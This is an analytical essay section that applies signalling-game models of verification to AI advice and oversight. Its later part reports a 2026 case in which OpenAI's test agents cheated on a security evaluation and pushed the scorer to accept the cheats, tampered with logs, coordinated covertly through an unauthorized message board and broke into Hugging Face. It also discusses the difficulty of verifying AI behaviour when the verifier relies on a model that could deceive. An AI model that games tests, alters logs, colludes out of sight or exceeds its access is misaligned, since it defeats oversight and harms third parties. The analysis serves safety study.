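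If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator stops the retrieval when it asks. The robot puts the probability that she minds the damage at 0.5, so the understanding is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per retrieval. An outside inspector who charged nothing would have to check 76 per cent of the shelves to be worth as much.

Tong proves that, when asking is worthwhile, operators who ignore the meaning of requests go wrong whenever they put the chance of a hazard at or below about 34 per cent. The request is then an off-path message, and it stays off-path if the operator follows the belief rule in Lupia and McCubbins's 1998 book and keeps her prior after an unexpected message. Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion gives a better answer here. A robot with a sound shelf could only lose 100 by asking, so a request must mean there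 is a hazard.

Tong also shows that the operator can correct her beliefs through repetition, either by learning from toppled loads that the hazard is common or by learning to connect requests with hazards. But the robot in this model shares her aims. A robot that wanted to complete every retrieval would never make a request, so she would need the inspector.

Honest advice can also do harm when somebody else responds to it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies whether an AI can help a defender with public advice that does not also help an attacker. Two of its examples involve an informed adviser that wants only what is best for the defender.

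In the first example, the defender is the principal, the AI is a truthful informant whom she trusts, and no verifier is needed. There are two equally likely states. The defender can guess the state or decline to guess, and the attacker chooses L or R at the same time.

| Defender's choice | Defender's payoff if the attacker plays L | Defender's payoff if the attacker plays R | Attacker's payoffs from L and R |
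|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses correctly | 2 | 4 | 1 and 0 |
| Declines to guess | 1 | 3 | 0 and 1 |
| Guesses wrongly | −10 | −10 | 0 and 0 |

Without the adviser, a guess is too risky, so the defender declines to guess, the attacker plays R, and the defender gets 3. With the adviser, she always guesses correctly, because that is better for her whatever the attacker does. The attacker expects this and plays L, so the defender gets 2.

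When the advice is public, the attacker acts on it, so he takes the principal's place in the signalling game. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI can prove which. The attacker does best with a major attack on a weak defender and none on a strong one. If he doesn't know which he faces, he makes a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. An AI that tries to help the defender will reveal when she is strong, because the attacker then stays away and she gets 3. He therefore infers from its silence that she is weak and makes a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

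In both examples the defender would be better off if the AI could promise to say nothing. The promise is not credible, because the AI would gain by breaking it in either state of the first example and whenever the defender is strong in the second. Mattsson and colleagues prove that such games exist, not that they are common. An auditor whose reports also reach a principal's opponents could create the same problem. For example, if a regulator published only the names of banks that passed a security inspection, attackers could infer which banks had not passed.

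### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports the findings of three outside investigators. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

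OpenAI had been testing whether the agents could exploit security flaws. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the automated scorer accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Although OpenAI ran the agents in separate environments, about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

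This case only loosely matches the 1994 game. The public and its legislators are the principal, because they must decide how much freedom to leave AI companies. OpenAI is the agent and the main informant, and the METR team is the verifier.

Lupia and McCubbins assume that everybody knows *v*, the chance of verification, but nobody knew the chance that outsiders would investigate this incident. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that companies disclose such incidents voluntarily, and that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the week of the attack. The agents had been active for about two months. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

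If companies choose which incidents outsiders can investigate, and show any preference for mild ones, the lack of an investigation is evidence that an incident was severe. In an invented example, one incident in five is severe, and companies invite outsiders to examine half of the mild incidents and none of the severe ones. The chance that an uninvestigated incident was severe is then 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or one third, rather than one fifth.

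The verifier in the 1994 game is always right, whereas the METR team could not read all the evidence in the time it had. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators say they noticed no case of the model lying in its analysis, but "we are not confident we would have detected it". Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage from GPT-5.6 Sol, but thinks that will probably change with future models.

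The team did notice one fault in the AI analysis. Wijk told the Indian Express that it was often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning. A credulous verifier, like a captured one, is more likely to miss a deception than to invent one, so the team's findings of misconduct deserve more weight than any failure to find more. Using a related model for the analysis also risks a shared blind spot, as with auditors who all depend on the same data.

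A penalty deters an informant only if he minds it. The investigators found agents that described themselves as "sacrificing" for the swarm, and Mother Jones reports that one went along with an experiment that would make it fail its own task. Suppose a successful cheat gains 10 for each agent, and an agent caught cheating loses 40. An agent that cares only about itself is honest when *v* is at least 0.2. An agent that cared equally about the gains of all 1,200 agents, and bore the penalty alone, would cheat unless *v* were above 0.997.

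Li and colleagues' penalty works regardless of what the agent cares about, because it is applied during training and changes how the agent behaves afterwards. For a system already in use, the penalty has to fall on the company, which can respond to it.

*v* also varies between lies. Li and colleagues eliminated the use of forbidden tools, which leaves a trace in the record, but some deception remained in role-play, where the agent could misstate its motives. Agents that can alter logs reduce *v* even for lies that would otherwise leave a trace. METR established within six days that the agents had cheated and how they had coordinated. Explaining why they cheated is harder. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outsiders also examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether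 the company's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects such a full investigation to take weeks or months.
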